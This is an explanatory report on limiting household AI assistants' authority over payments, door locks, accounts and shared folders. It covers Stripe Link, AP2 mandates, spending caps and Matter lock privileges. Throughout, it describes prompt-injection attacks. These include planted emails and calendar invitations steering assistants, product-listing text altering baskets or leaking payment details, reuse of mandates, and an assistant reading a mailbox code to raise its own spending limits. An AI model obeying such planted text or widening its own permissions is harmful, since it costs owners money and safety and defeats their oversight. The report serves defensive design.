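Nobody knows yet whether models would use less of the budget if they could see how much each permission takes from it. The October experiment with privilege labels is encouraging, but the models in it had no budget. The ceiling and budget work without the model's cooperation, provided that every route to a resource passes through the software that issues permissions. In the household, a login code in the mailbox could let the assistant into an account without using any of the budget.

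### Getting the rule right

Each of these designs needs a correct rule, and an instruction like "restock the kitchen" is too vague to provide one. A rule based on last month's orders would block a different brand of eggs when the usual one is sold out, while a rule that allows any groceries would permit caviar. A more capable model can make a better guess about what the owner wants, but the owner may not have decided yet what counts as restocking.

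Rules written by models are sometimes too strict and sometimes too permissive, as Noyan's error rates show. *Environment Steering* (2026), which also uses a model to write rules for each task, warns of both problems. People checked its rules by hand, so its results may be better than an unattended system would achieve.

Sharma and colleagues argue that ambiguity is a separate problem from excessive permission. Even a clear request to send Bob $100 gives an assistant far too much authority under OAuth. They are right, but an owner has to deal with both problems at once. To handle ambiguity, they suggest that the assistant read its interpretation back before acting, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary. This works well for a shopping list, but an owner who has to confirm every errand may stop reading the confirmations.

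An attacker can also target the model that writes the rule. Noyan warns that the permission classifier will grant too many permissions if someone has tampered with the task description. In a household, the owner can accidentally cause the same problem by forwarding a stranger's email with the words "please sort this out", because most of the request is then the stranger's text.

The strictest defence is to derive rules only from trusted input, as Conseca does. A planted email then can't influence the rules, because the model that writes them never reads it. But this also excludes facts the task depends on. If a plumber's name and number appear only in an email, for example, the model can't write a rule that limits messages to that plumber.

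Progent lets the assistant use what it learns to narrow its permissions but never to widen them. The assistant can therefore use information from an email without gaining authority from it. The first rule must be broad enough for the whole task, or the owner will have to approve an extension.

Narrowing isn't completely safe either. Suppose the first rule lets the assistant email any address, and a planted message persuades the model that the attacker's address is the plumber's. The solver would automatically accept a new rule limiting email to that address, because it only narrows the assistant's permissions. The assistant would gain no new authority, but it would write to the attacker and be unable to reach the plumber. The defence works much better if the first rule allows only addresses the owner has already saved.

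A model can reasonably draft the grocery rule if the owner sets a cap on total spending that the model can't change. For the door, Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to add hand-written policies or ask the user to confirm. For the plumber, the owner only has to write one such rule, covering the front door on Tuesday from 2 to 4 pm.

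## Limiting what an assistant can buy

A spending cap restrains an assistant only if whoever moves the money enforces it. Pasting a card number into a chat sets no such cap. Online shops generally accept the number for any amount up to the card's credit limit, and it keeps working until the card expires or the owner cancels it. Anyone who gets a copy of the number can use it too, including a dishonest shop where the assistant once placed an order.

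Two newer designs give the assistant narrower permission to pay. The payments company Stripe issues a credential that works for only one purchase. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the assistant presents a mandate, which is a signed statement of what it may buy or pay. The shop and the payment provider can check this mandate.

### A separate card for each purchase

Link is Stripe's digital wallet, where people save cards and bank accounts to pay faster online. Stripe opened it to assistants in 2026. By October it served about 200 of them, including Muse, Instinct and Grok Bot, according to Konrad (2026) in *Data*.

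Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes the process for developers. Suppose the household assistant has filled a basket with $92 of groceries. The purchase then goes as follows:

1. The assistant sends Link a spend request with the amount, the seller and the reason for the purchase. The reason has to be at least 100 characters long, because the owner reads it when deciding.
2. Link asks the owner to approve. The owner has 30 minutes, after which the request expires.
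3. The owner approves with a passkey, face scan or fingerprint.
4. Link gives the assistant a card number that works once.
5. The assistant enters the number in the shop's checkout form, and Link charges the card or bank account that the owner saved.

Neither the assistant nor the shop receives the owner's real card number. Link doesn't accept a password in step 3 because that step is meant to confirm that a person is approving. Link's help page gives the window as 30 minutes in one answer and 10 minutes in another, so an owner should plan for 10.

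This approval step is outside the household assistant's settings, so the assistant can't switch it off there. But Link protects only payments that go through it. An order paid for with the grocery shop's store credit, or with a card already saved in the shop account, never reaches step 1.

The owner sometimes has to approve a purchase before the final price is known, because some shops calculate shipping and tax only after the buyer enters a card. If the $92 basket comes to $104, the assistant has to submit the new total for the owner to approve again. Link then tries to raise the amount the card covers. An assistant could avoid the second approval by asking for $110 at the start, but the owner would then have approved spending up to $18 above the basket price.

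Link also lets an assistant retry a spend request after an error without creating a duplicate. The assistant attaches a unique key to the request, and if it sends the same key again, Link returns the original request. A hijacked assistant could create extra requests by using new keys, but the owner would still have to approve them.

The approval covers an amount of money, not a particular product. Link tells owners they are responsible for whatever the assistant buys, even if it accidentally picks a different product from the one it showed them. The one-time card therefore limits how much the assistant can spend and how often, but a $92 order will go through even if it contains the wrong groceries.

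On top of individual approvals, Link can apply limits per purchase, per day and per thirty days, and the assistant can look up how much of each remains. Link bases these limits on the assistant and the owner's purchase behaviour, and the owner can't raise them. They help against fraud, but they aren't a household budget chosen by the owner.

### Whether the owner can approve a budget in advance

Approving every small purchase is tiresome, and many owners would prefer to set a weekly budget and let the assistant spend within it. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* advertises this option with the line "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest".

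The feature doesn't seem to have arrived for ordinary Link users by late November 2026. When the wallet launched, Hill wrote in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that the owner had to review each request and that spending limits and purchases without approval were planned. On October 19, Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026) still described budgets as a future function. In late November, Link's help page listed biometric approval as a requirement for every purchase. The products built on Link also require approval for each purchase. Stripe says that Muse asks its owner to approve each total in the chat, and The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet* reports the same rule for Anthropic's assistant for small businesses.

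The assistant Instinct may be an exception. BTC-ECHO's *Stripe setzt beim Bezahlen mit KI-Agenten auf Stablecoins* reports that selected US users can deposit money for purchases that Instinct then makes, but it doesn't say whether they still approve each one. A deposit at least limits the loss to the balance.

Other companies already offer unattended spending on a small scale. Navoka, an assistant from the payments company Wirex, has its own bank account and debit card, separate from the owner's. The owner sets the permitted shops, countries, spending limits and daily caps (The Paypers, *Wirex launches Navoka AI payments agent*). The assistant can't change these rules. Wirex checks every card payment against them, and any payment outside them waits for the owner's decision. Navoka is available by invitation only. *Cashfree launches wallet that lets AI agents make payments for users* (Kawale,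 2026) describes a prepaid wallet in India with budgets and rules set by the owner. Assistants can so far use it only for bills.

Wirex's most important rule is that the assistant can't change its own limits, but this is easy to get wrong. According to *I-HITL* (2026), Circle, which offers cryptocurrency wallets for agents, emails the owner a one-time code before it changes a spending policy. An assistant that reads the owner's email could find the code and use it to change its own limits.

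Two incidents with cryptocurrency wallets show how a spending cap could limit losses. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent all of its tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) notes that this was reportedly an error, and that software can check a cap or a list of permitted recipients without establishing what the agent intended. In the other incident, an attacker sent the wallet of the AI model Grok a membership token that raised Grok's permissions, then got Grok to pass on a hidden transfer instruction. The transfer cost about $150,000. A cap would not have helped if the membership token could have raised it too.

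### Checking each payment as it happens

A company that builds assistants can also issue them payment cards. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes cards with built-in rules, such as a travel card that only airlines and hotels can charge, or a card limited to $100 per purchase and $1,000 a month.

The company can also have its own software approve or decline each charge in real time. When someone tries to charge the card, Stripe sends the software the seller's name and business category, the amount, and any notes the company attached to the card, such as which order the card is for. If the software doesn't respond within two seconds, the default limit, Stripe decides using the card's own rules.

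This makes the card's own rules more important than they look. Suppose the live check allows only one grocery shop, while the card's rules allow any shop up to $1,000 a month. If the company's server crashes, the assistant can spend the $1,000 anywhere. An attacker who can slow the server down gets the same result. The company should therefore set the card's rules as though the live check didn't exist. Two seconds is also far too short to ask the owner anything.

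The live check has less information than a person at the till. It can use the seller and the amount, but it can't distinguish a basket of vegetables from a gift card of the same value unless the company has linked the card to an order.

Stripe suggests that software track spending and notify the cardholder or adjust the limit when spending approaches it. This is sensible if the software belongs to the owner or the company, but an assistant that can adjust the limit on its own spending can override that limit.

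The card networks are building their own version of these credentials. Stripe lists an "agentic network token" as another way for an agent to pay, which Visa or Mastercard creates from an Issuing card. Exame reports that Visa and Mastercard have also announced a partnership with the payments company Ant International to verify agents' identities before allowing transactions. An identity check lets the shop confirm which assistant is paying, but an assistant following instructions from a malicious email will still pass it.

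### How much a weekly cap can lose

Under a cap of $150 a week, the total loss also depends on how soon someone notices the problem. If a hijacked assistant makes purchases for ten days before the owner looks at the account, the loss can exceed $150.

If the $150 weekly cap resets every Monday, the assistant can spend at most $450 in ten days, because ten days can include parts of three calendar weeks. It could spend $150 on a Sunday, $150 during the week that starts the next day, and $150 on the Monday or Tuesday after that.

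A rolling limit counts spending over the last seven days, whatever day of the week it is. Under a $150 limit, an assistant that spends $150 on the first day can spend another $150 on the eighth, but then has to wait until the fifteenth to spend more. The most it can spend in any 14 days is $300.

In general, with a cap *C* for every *w* days and *d* days before anyone notices, the largest possible loss is

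*C* × ⌈*d*/*w*⌉ with a rolling limit, and

*C* × (1 + ⌈(*d* − 1)/*w*⌉) with calendar periods,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. For a cap of $150 a week this gives:

| Days before anyone notices | Rolling limit | Calendar weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $150 | $300 |
| 10 | $300 | $450 |
| 30 | $750 | $900 |

The choice of reset rule costs the owner at most one extra week's cap. Slow detection costs much more, so a message after every purchase, sent where the assistant can't delete it, may help more than a lower cap.

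A daily limit can also close the gap. With limits of $50 a day and $150 a week, the ten-day loss can't exceed $300 even if the week resets on Monday, because the assistant can't spend a whole week's allowance on one Sunday. But the owner then couldn't buy $92 of groceries in one order. A household that shops once a week is better off with the rolling limit.

These figures hold only if one cap covers all of the assistant's spending. If the assistant holds three cards, each with its own $150 cap, the losses triple. Stripe lets companies set limits per cardholder as well as per card, which solves this for cards from the same company. Product documentation is also vague about how limits reset. Stripe calls the limits on Issuing cards rolling but, on the same page, refers to waiting for the next period to reset, so anyone relying on the difference should test it.

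### Mandates that a shop can check

With Link, an assistant needs approval before it can spend money. The shop isn't involved in the approval and sees an ordinary card payment. In AP2, the shop also checks that the assistant is allowed to buy what is in the basket. Version 0.2 of AP2, which Google released in April 2026, added support for purchases that an assistant completes after its owner has left, as Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Mandate*.

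The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles:

| Role | What it does |
|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the basket and makes the purchase |
| Trusted surface | Shows the owner what they are about to approve and obtains the signature |
| Merchant | Signs the basket and checks that the assistant may buy it |
| Credential provider | Checks that the assistant may pay, and releases a payment credential |
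| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the credential is for this basket, and takes the payment |

The shopping agent is normally a language model, but the trusted surface must not be one. Whatever a company uses elsewhere, it must run the mandate checks in ordinary software. One company may play several or all five roles. The checks then depend on that company's software alone, and the owner loses some of the protection of having different parties hold different keys.

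An assistant needs a checkout mandate to show the merchant that it may buy a specific basket, and a payment mandate to show the credential provider that it may pay for that basket.

A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a text, ties the two mandates together. Any change to the text produces a different hash. The merchant signs the basket, with its products and prices, and both mandates contain the hash of that signed basket. If the assistant tries to use the payment mandate for another basket, the hashes don't match and the payment fails, even if both baskets cost $92.

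The hash also keeps the shopping list fairly private, because the credential provider can work with it without seeing the groceries. A provider could otherwise hash many likely baskets and look for a match, so the specification requires merchants to use a signature method that gives a different result each time. This prevents anyone from computing the hashes in advance. Under PAuth, by contrast, every service involved receives the full text of the owner's task.

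When the owner is present, they see the finished basket and approve it. When the owner is away, the assistant uses open mandates, which contain constraints in place of a finished basket. For the household, the steps would be:

1. The owner approves a pair of open mandates on the trusted surface. They allow purchases from one grocery shop, up to $150, until 8 pm, and they name the assistant's own signing key, so no other program can use them.
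2. The assistant fills a basket and the shop signs it.
3. The assistant signs closed mandates for that basket with its own key.
4. The credential provider and the shop each receive an open mandate together with its closed one. They check that the signatures are valid and that the purchase satisfies the owner's constraints.
5. The credential provider releases a payment credential, and the shop completes the sale.

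This is a form of attenuation, because the assistant can turn the owner's constraints into a specific purchase but can't relax them. It works only if constraints are set. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) examines the two sample shopping agents that Google publishes with version 0.2 of the protocol. The sample for absent owners sets permitted payees and a price range. The sample for owners who are present sets no constraints, and the protocol's software treats an empty list of constraints as satisfied, so a developer who starts from that sample has to remember to add them.

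### Who stops an open mandate from being used twice

An open mandate for $150 should pay for only one basket. The specification forbids the shopping agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a receipt showing that the previous attempt was rejected. The stated purpose is to stop an agent from approving several different baskets with the same mandate.

This rule is addressed to the assistant, and the same specification calls any role run by a language model "a potential attacker". An honest assistant will follow the rule. But the rule has to stop purchases by an assistant that has just followed instructions hidden in a product page, and that assistant might ignore it.

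The specification's main list of checks for merchants and credential providers covers hashes and constraints, and refers to separate processing rules for the rest. The list itself doesn't include a check for whether a mandate has already been used. Aviv and colleagues assign that check to the parties that verify the mandates. Under their security requirements, a closed mandate may authorize only one purchase. An open mandate may authorize several only if its constraints allow repeated use and the running total stays within the budget.

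The verifier is the right place for this duty, but not every verifier can carry it out. A grocery shop that receives the mandate can check its own records, but it can't tell that the assistant presented the same mandate to a bakery ten minutes earlier. If the constraints allow four shops and each one checks only its own sale, a $150 mandate can pay for $600 of goods.

The credential provider is better placed because it releases the money for all four purchases. It would have to record the first use before releasing the credential, since a hijacked assistant could send all four requests at once. Aviv and colleagues rate mandate reuse as slightly more severe with several agents working together (6.7 out of 10) than with a single agent (6.3), because several agents can use the same authorization simultaneously. The problem would return if an owner's mandate allowed cards from two providers,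 as each provider would see only the purchases made with its own card.

Until a provider confirms that it counts earlier uses, an owner can reduce the risk by naming a single shop and setting a short expiry time. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the assistant finish its task.

### What researchers found when they attacked AP2

In January 2026, Debi and colleagues published the first prompt-injection attacks on AP2 in *Whispers of Wealth*, a study of version 0.1. According to Louck and colleagues, the test had a shopping agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash buy basketball shoes in ten trials. One attack used text in a product's description to push that product up the agent's ranking. In the other, a malicious user got the agent to disclose another user's payment details. The signed mandates did not prevent either attack. Because the study used only one task and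 one example of each attack, it shows that such attacks are possible but provides little evidence of how often they would succeed.

Aviv and colleagues analysed version 0.2 in August and took a broader approach. They listed 48 threats and scored each one in five arrangements of shops, agents and tools. The score is

(*base severity* + *agent factors*) ÷ 2 × 0.97.

The base severity comes from a standard 0-to-10 scale for software flaws. The agent factors are ten properties, such as autonomy and use of memory, each of which adds 0, 0.5 or 1. The multiplier is 0.97 because the attacks have been demonstrated but not observed in real use.

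Eight of the 48 threats reached the "high" band, which starts at 7.0, in at least one arrangement. In one of these, an attacker plants misleading text before the owner or the assistant signs anything. This threat had a base severity of 8.3, agent factors of 6.5 and a final score of 7.2. No complete public AP2 system was available, so Aviv and colleagues built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight threats.

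The scores rank the threats before a company has added any defences, and they don't estimate how often attacks will happen. Reuse of a mandate has a base severity of 8.9, higher than that of planted text, but the averaging puts it in the medium band because it depends less on the behaviour of a language model. The lower ranking doesn't reduce the harm to an owner who loses $600 to a reused mandate.

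Some of the risk comes from how companies arrange the system. The owner may approve a purchase from a marketplace while a seller they have never heard of supplies the product and sets the price. The assistant and the shop may also rely on the same tool server for product searches and stock levels, so someone who takes over that server can influence both sides of the sale.

Louck and colleagues measured success rates in September on Google's unmodified sample software for version 0.2, using the inexpensive Gemini Flash-Lite models associated with it. The attacker controlled only the text of product listings. There were three kinds of attack:

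- An instruction in the listing made the assistant look up another person's payment methods. It succeeded in 90% of trials.
- An instruction changed the basket, for example by adding an item, raising a price or redirecting the payment. It succeeded in 56%.
- A false factual claim, such as that the cheaper product was no longer sold, led the assistant to choose a more expensive one. It succeeded in 73.3%.

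The third figure comes from a newer model than the first two. The false claim worked only 23.3% of the time on the older model, so the newer one was more vulnerable to it. Louck and colleagues also refined the wording of the attacks against the undefended system and reported results from the final round, so the rates are closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve than to the success rate of an average attempt.

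The lookup attack happens before there is a basket, so no mandate exists yet to constrain it. The credential provider is another confused deputy because it answers a request that names someone else's email address. It can prevent the leak by refusing lookups for any account other than the one signed in.

The false claim is the hardest to deal with. It contains no instruction that a model could learn to ignore, and it worked to some extent on all seventeen Google models tested. It worked only 1.2% of the time on one of two models from other companies, so some models can resist it. But Louck and colleagues found that a buyer could not tell which ones would from their price or vendor.

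### What a valid signature leaves out

The three studies used different methods but agree that a valid signature shows only that the mandate came from the right key and that nobody altered it afterwards. The purchase may still not be what the owner wanted, because the assistant may have read something false before anyone signed.

Suppose the owner asks for a coffee grinder for up to $80. The shop offers a suitable one for $40 and another for $75, but the seller claims in the product text that the $75 model has replaced the cheaper one. The assistant buys the $75 model. The shop is the right one, the price is under the limit, the basket matches the listing and every signature is valid, but the owner has paid $35 too much.

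Approving the finished basket in person wouldn't necessarily help. The owner would see a $75 grinder, which is within the budget, and would have no reason to think of the $40 one. The screen might also show the basket inaccurately.

For a single purchase, a false claim that a product has been discontinued can reasonably be treated as ordinary misleading advertising. A person might believe it too, and nobody expects a payment system to prevent that. But thousands of assistants use the same model, so a seller can test different wordings on it and keep the one that works. Such testing is cheap. Louck and colleagues spent $7.35 to run 1,440 test scenarios on eight models.

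AP2's security guidance states that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and relies on constraints to limit the damage. With a cap of $80, the owner of the grinder can lose no more than $80. But constraints can't make the assistant choose well among the products that satisfy them.

Louck and colleagues propose a defence, A-VIP, that treats each of the three attacks separately. To protect the lookup, A-VIP ensures that the assistant no longer handles the account name. The assistant instead receives a single-use token tied to one login session, one basket and one merchant, so it cannot ask about anyone else.

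A-VIP protects the basket by keeping a record of what the shop displayed. It rejects a basket if a product or price differs from that record, if the quantity is larger than the owner asked for, if the total doesn't add up, or if the payment goes to someone other than the merchant who displayed the product. Tax and shipping can still appear as separate lines. The checks compare names and numbers rather than judging whether a seller's text is honest, so rewording an attack doesn't get around them. They blocked the first two kinds of attack without rejecting any legitimate purchases.

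A-VIP's only defense against the false claim is to require the owner's confirmation. It does this when the owner gave no budget and the assistant is about to choose the more expensive of two suitable products. If the owner gave a budget, A-VIP doesn't require confirmation, and the $75 grinder goes through. The budget saves the owner from confirming every expensive choice, but it also removes the only warning. An owner who cares about the price difference could set a lower limit for that item, or ask the assistant to report the cheapest suitable product alongside its choice. The report would help only if it were based on the shop's listing, not on the assistant's conclusion that the cheaper model was gone.

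Better models will reduce these losses, though unevenly, and an owner may not know which model a product uses. In the *Agent Money Benchmark* (November 2026), Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each failed only one of 80 payment tasks and made no payment or budget errors. GPT-6 Astra also passed all 26 tasks that involved dishonest sellers, while GPT-6 Luna passed two. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times.

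Repeat charges and charges above the listed price made up 112 of the 141 scams recorded in the benchmark, or 79%. Ordinary software can catch both, whichever model did the shopping, by comparing each charge with earlier receipts and the shop's price list.

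## Limiting authority over doors and accounts

A household can usually reverse a bad purchase, but it can't undo an entry through the front door or make a stranger forget what they read in a private folder. Limits on doors and accounts therefore have to apply before the assistant acts.

### Using a lock and administering it

Using an access system means locking a door, unlocking it or signing in to an account. Administering it means deciding who else can do these things and when, for example by adding people, resetting passwords or changing the hours when a door code works.

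Permission to administer a lock or account effectively includes permission to use it, even though permission screens may list the two separately. A household assistant that may add people to the door list but may not unlock the door can still create a code and text it to someone standing outside. Likewise, an assistant that can reset an account's password ends up with a working password. Permission to use a lock doesn't include permission to administer it, and it is easier to revoke. An assistant that can only unlock the door loses that power when the owner withdraws the permission, but a code created by an assistant with administrative permission may keep working until someone notices and deletes it.

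Removing access, such as deleting last month's guest code, is a safer part of administration for an owner to delegate. But a misled assistant might still delete the code that the owner's daughter uses after school.

*Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined 499 apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform and found that more than 55% had more privilege than they needed because the platform's permissions were too coarse. For example, an app that only had to lock a door could also unlock it. In one attack, the researchers exploited an existing app to program a new PIN into a lock, which let them open it themselves.

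Owners have good reasons to want an assistant's help with administration. Xataka's *Google ya permite a cualquier agente de IA que controle tu casa* reports that a journalist at The Verge used Claude to set up Home Assistant, an open-source smart-home platform, and found that it easily handled troubleshooting and building automations. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol Client* notes that the platform groups its AI tools into sets, some of which work only for administrators. An owner who gives an assistant the administrator tools for an afternoon of setup should remove them afterwards.

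### Mistakes that a household can't undo

Locking a door by mistake is usually less harmful than unlocking it. Someone may have to wait outside, but no stranger gets in. It is therefore fairly safe to let the household assistant keep its permission to lock the front door, as long as people inside can always open it by hand. The exception is when someone can't safely wait outside, such as a child who comes home from school in freezing weather.

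Cameras and alarms have the same asymmetry. If the assistant turns a camera on by mistake, the owner can delete the unwanted recording, but if it mistakenly turns one off during a burglary, nobody can recover the lost footage. Turning a camera on can still invade someone's privacy, so the more secure setting isn't always harmless.

The door also protects people other than the owner. For convenience, an owner may accept a small yearly risk that the assistant wrongly unlocks it, but a partner, a child and a lodger then bear that risk too. The owner can't waive the other residents' interest in a locked door.

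The same goes for information about them. Google tells developers of security devices not to log personal information about anyone but the main user without that person's consent, and gives the example of a doorbell that records who is at the door. But Google also advertises Home MCP, among other uses, as a way for parents to ask an agent what the children did when they got home and get the video clips back, according to *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026). Many parents would find that reasonable for a seven-year-old, but it is harder to defend for a lodger, whose comings and goings are in the same event history.

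*Agents At The Door* reports that Google requires a separate authorization from a household manager before an agent can use data about familiar faces. The manager may not be the person whose face is in the data. A fairer design would alert every adult in the house when someone adds a door code or gives an agent camera access, and would let any of them suspend the change.

### What Google blocks, and what it leaves open

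Google's Home MCP doesn't let any outside agent unlock doors, whatever else the owner has permitted. Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* reports that agents also can't open garage doors or disarm security alarms. In developer documentation that Constantin quotes, Google warns that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour". Google enforces the ban on its own servers, so it still applies when an agent has been misled.

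Shivam points out in *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world* that Home Assistant lets the owner decide, device by device, what an AI program may see. An owner can hide the bedroom camera and expose the hall light. Google's Home MCP shows an agent every device, including the front-door lock, but does not let the agent unlock it. Google's approach protects people who never look at the settings, while Home Assistant's fits the individual household better if someone takes the trouble to set it up. The two approaches would work well together, with a few fixed bans that override the owner's list of devices.

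To set up Home MCP, the owner has to create a project in Google's cloud service, configure the consent screen and obtain a secret that the agent uses to connect. Constantin reports that Google suggests asking the agent to do this setup. That saves the owner a tedious job, but if the agent signs in to the owner's cloud account to do it, it can reach the settings that control its own access. It is therefore worth signing the agent out afterwards.

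At launch, agents could operate devices but couldn't create automations, which are stored rules such as "turn off the heating when everyone leaves". According to TecnoAndroid's *Google Home si aggiorna*, an update dated November 11 lets agents view, create and change automations, including ones the owner made in the Google Home app. They can switch an automation off but can't permanently delete it, and Google still blocks security-sensitive actions.

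This gives agents some administrative power over the house. An automation can keep running after the conversation that produced it, so a planted instruction could have effects for weeks. If the owner relies on an automation to lock the front door at 11 pm, an agent might also leave the door unlocked just by switching that automation off, unless Google treats the change as security-sensitive.

Google's ban also doesn't cover rules in other systems. If the lock maker's own app unlocks the door whenever the hall light comes on, an agent that can switch on the light can unlock the door. The owner would have to include that rule when working out the assistant's effective authority.

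Devices other than doors can also be dangerous. The November update added support for kitchen appliances, electric-car chargers, and smoke and carbon monoxide detectors, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Google Home* (2026). Depending on which functions Google exposes, a misled agent that heats an oven in an empty house could do more damage than one that unlocks the door.

*Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that text from a stranger could make an AI assistant operate household devices. The attack began with a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions, sent to a user of Google's assistant, Gemini. When the user later asked about upcoming appointments, Gemini read the invitation and could then be steered into operating devices such as lights, shutters and a boiler. Google, which the researchers had told beforehand, responded with better detection of planted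 instructions and more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions. Keeping calendar text away from whatever controls these devices would have prevented the effects, even without a ban on unlocking doors, which would not have stopped them.

### The older rule of a second check

Gemini reaches devices directly through Google Home rather than through Home MCP. Google's developer policies allow unlocking by voice or app, but they require a second check before any operation that leaves a device less secure or disabled, such as unlocking a door, turning off a camera or disabling an alarm. The check can be a PIN, a password or a confirmation on a secured phone.

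Makers of cloud-connected devices may let users opt out of the check after it is set up, if the wording is clear. *Google sets some guidelines for Assistant-enabled smart devices* (Perrigo, 2021) already described this arrangement, including a warning that Google had drafted for device makers to show.

A PIN is a better safeguard for commands spoken to a smart speaker than for requests typed to a chat assistant. Others in the room may overhear a spoken PIN, but it stops a burglar from unlocking the door by shouting commands from outside. An owner who types the PIN into a chat gives it to the assistant, which may be able to reuse it later without the owner's approval. Confirming on a phone avoids this problem if the assistant can't operate the phone.

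The setting that turns off the second check needs as much protection as the lock. If the owner turns the check off to let in one visitor, it stays off for the next one. An assistant that can change this setting has an override, even if it has never had permission to unlock anything.

### Privileges inside the lock

Matter, the industry standard that lets smart-home devices from different makers work together, separates using a device from administering it. Each device keeps its own list of which controllers may do what, with four main levels of privilege. Each level includes the ones above it in this table.

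| Matter privilege | What it allows on a door lock |
|---|---|
| View | Reading whether the door is locked |
| Operate | Locking and unlocking |
| Manage | Changing lasting settings, such as how soon the door relocks |
| Administer | Creating users, codes and schedules, and changing who holds which privilege |

An entry in a device's privilege list can limit a privilege to one of the device's functions. A controller that can administer only the lock function can't edit the list, but it can still create door codes, and one code is enough to let a burglar in.

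The levels are a little coarser than the household wants. Operate covers both locking and unlocking, so an assistant that should only lock the door needs an enforcement point in front of the lock to refuse unlock commands. Fernandes and colleagues criticised SmartThings for similarly coarse permissions.

Matter locks can also require a PIN with every remote command to lock or unlock. The lock checks the PIN itself, so an attacker who takes over the assistant can't open the door without it. This works only if the assistant never learns the PIN. For instance, the owner's phone could add it to the command after the owner confirms. A controller with the Administer privilege can turn the requirement off.

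The standard provides for guest codes that work at set hours each week, between a start and an end time, or only once. These features are optional, so an owner who plans to use them should check that the lock has them.

### Three ways to let the plumber in

If a plumber is due between 2 and 4 pm while the owner is out, the owner could let the assistant unlock the door, let it issue a door code that works for those two hours, or approve a code that the assistant has prepared.

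To unlock the door, the assistant needs the Operate privilege, which has no built-in time limit. If the owner grants it on Monday and forgets about it, a misled assistant can open the door to anyone, at any hour, for as long as the permission lasts. If a plumber is due on Tuesday between 2 and 4 pm, an enforcement point that accepts only one unlock command, during that window, limits the assistant to one opening. The assistant still has to decide whether the person outside is the plumber, and a text reading "I'm here, please open" could come from anyone who knows about the appointment.

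Issuing a code that expires at 4 pm is riskier than it looks, because an assistant with the Administer privilege needed to create it can also issue a permanent one. A planted email could lead the assistant to create a second code for an attacker, and because the plumber's visit would go normally, the owner might not find the extra code for months. Separate software could hold the privilege and create only one code, for that Tuesday, on the assistant's behalf. The worst the assistant could then do is send that code to the wrong person.

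To arrange a prepared code, the assistant fills in a request with the plumber's name and phone number and the date and hours of the visit. The lock maker's app shows the request to the owner. If the owner approves it, the app creates the code and sends it directly to the plumber's number. The assistant needs no privilege on the lock and never sees the code.

| Arrangement | What a misled assistant could do |
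|---|---|
| Assistant unlocks, no time limit | Open the door to anyone at any time |
| Assistant unlocks once, Tuesday 2 to 4 pm | Open the door to the wrong person during the visit |
| Assistant issues codes freely | Give anyone lasting access |
| Assistant issues one code through limiting software | Send a two-hour code to the wrong person |
| Owner approves a prepared code | Propose a wrong number or time, which the owner may miss |

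The prepared code is the best choice for a planned visit like this, but its weak point is the phone number. If the assistant took the number from a forged email, the owner will see the right name next to the wrong number and may not notice, because few people know their plumber's number by heart. The app could show whether the number matches a saved contact, or the owner could copy the number from an old invoice.

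It also fits Google's ban, because the assistant sends no unlock command and the code comes from the lock maker. None of the arrangements controls what the plumber does inside or stops the plumber from passing the code to a colleague.

### Recovery mail, one-time codes and shared folders

As with a lock, using an online account to read a bank statement or place a grocery order is different from administering it. Someone who can change the password, the recovery address or the list of trusted devices can shut the owner out.

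The recovery mailbox is often the most powerful account in the household, since it can be used to reset the passwords of many others. Hiding reset messages from the assistant stops it from using the mailbox to gain control of the front door, but the filter has to recognise every company's messages, including new ones. A separate mailbox for recovery is more dependable. The owner registers the lock, the bank and the main email account to an address that the assistant has never had access to, and the assistant keeps the everyday mailbox with its receipts and appointments. The separate address must not use the everyday one for its own recovery, because the assistant could then use the everyday mailbox to get into the separate one.

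A one-time code proves only that someone could read the message containing it. An owner who pastes a code into a chat to help the assistant sign in to a shop means to grant one session, but if the code was actually for changing the recovery address, the assistant gets far more control over the account. Both codes may be six digits, so the owner should read the whole message before passing one on. Passkeys keep a secret key on the owner's device or in a password manager, so the assistant has no code to copy, but they help less if the assistant can use the password manager. Many services also issue backup codes for a lost phone, and people tend to save these in a notes file that the assistant can search.

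Shared folders can widen an assistant's access over time, because permission for a folder usually covers files added later. An owner might share a folder of appliance manuals with the assistant in March. If a partner saves a passport scan there in June, the assistant can read it without anyone granting new permission. Anyone who can add files can also put text in front of the assistant, so the folder exposes it to prompt injection.

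For shared files, reading or editing is use, and inviting people is administration. The assistant should be able to put a file in a folder that the family already shares, but it should need the owner's approval to invite a new person or create a link that works for anyone who has it. Such a link is like a door code with no expiry date. If the folder holds a partner's tax papers, the partner should also have to approve.

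### A flat ban and an owner who can't reach the door

The case for banning assistants from unlocking doors is strong for most households. They lose little, because the owner can still use a phone or a guest code. In return, a planted email can't get an unlock command through a service that enforces the ban. Google can't tell which customers have set up their agents carefully, but it doesn't need to know this to enforce a ban.

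The ban is a much greater burden on an owner who can speak but can't get to the door or operate a phone. Suppose care workers visit this owner four times a day and let themselves in with scheduled codes, without involving the assistant. One Sunday morning the agency sends a replacement who has no code. The owner is awake, can see the replacement on the doorbell camera and wants to tell the assistant to "let her in", but an assistant on Home MCP can't do that.

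GoogleWatchBlog reports that owners of compatible locks can now add a house key to Google Wallet and unlock the door hands-free or with a tap of the phone. This helps someone coming home in a wheelchair, but not someone in bed who needs to let a visitor in.

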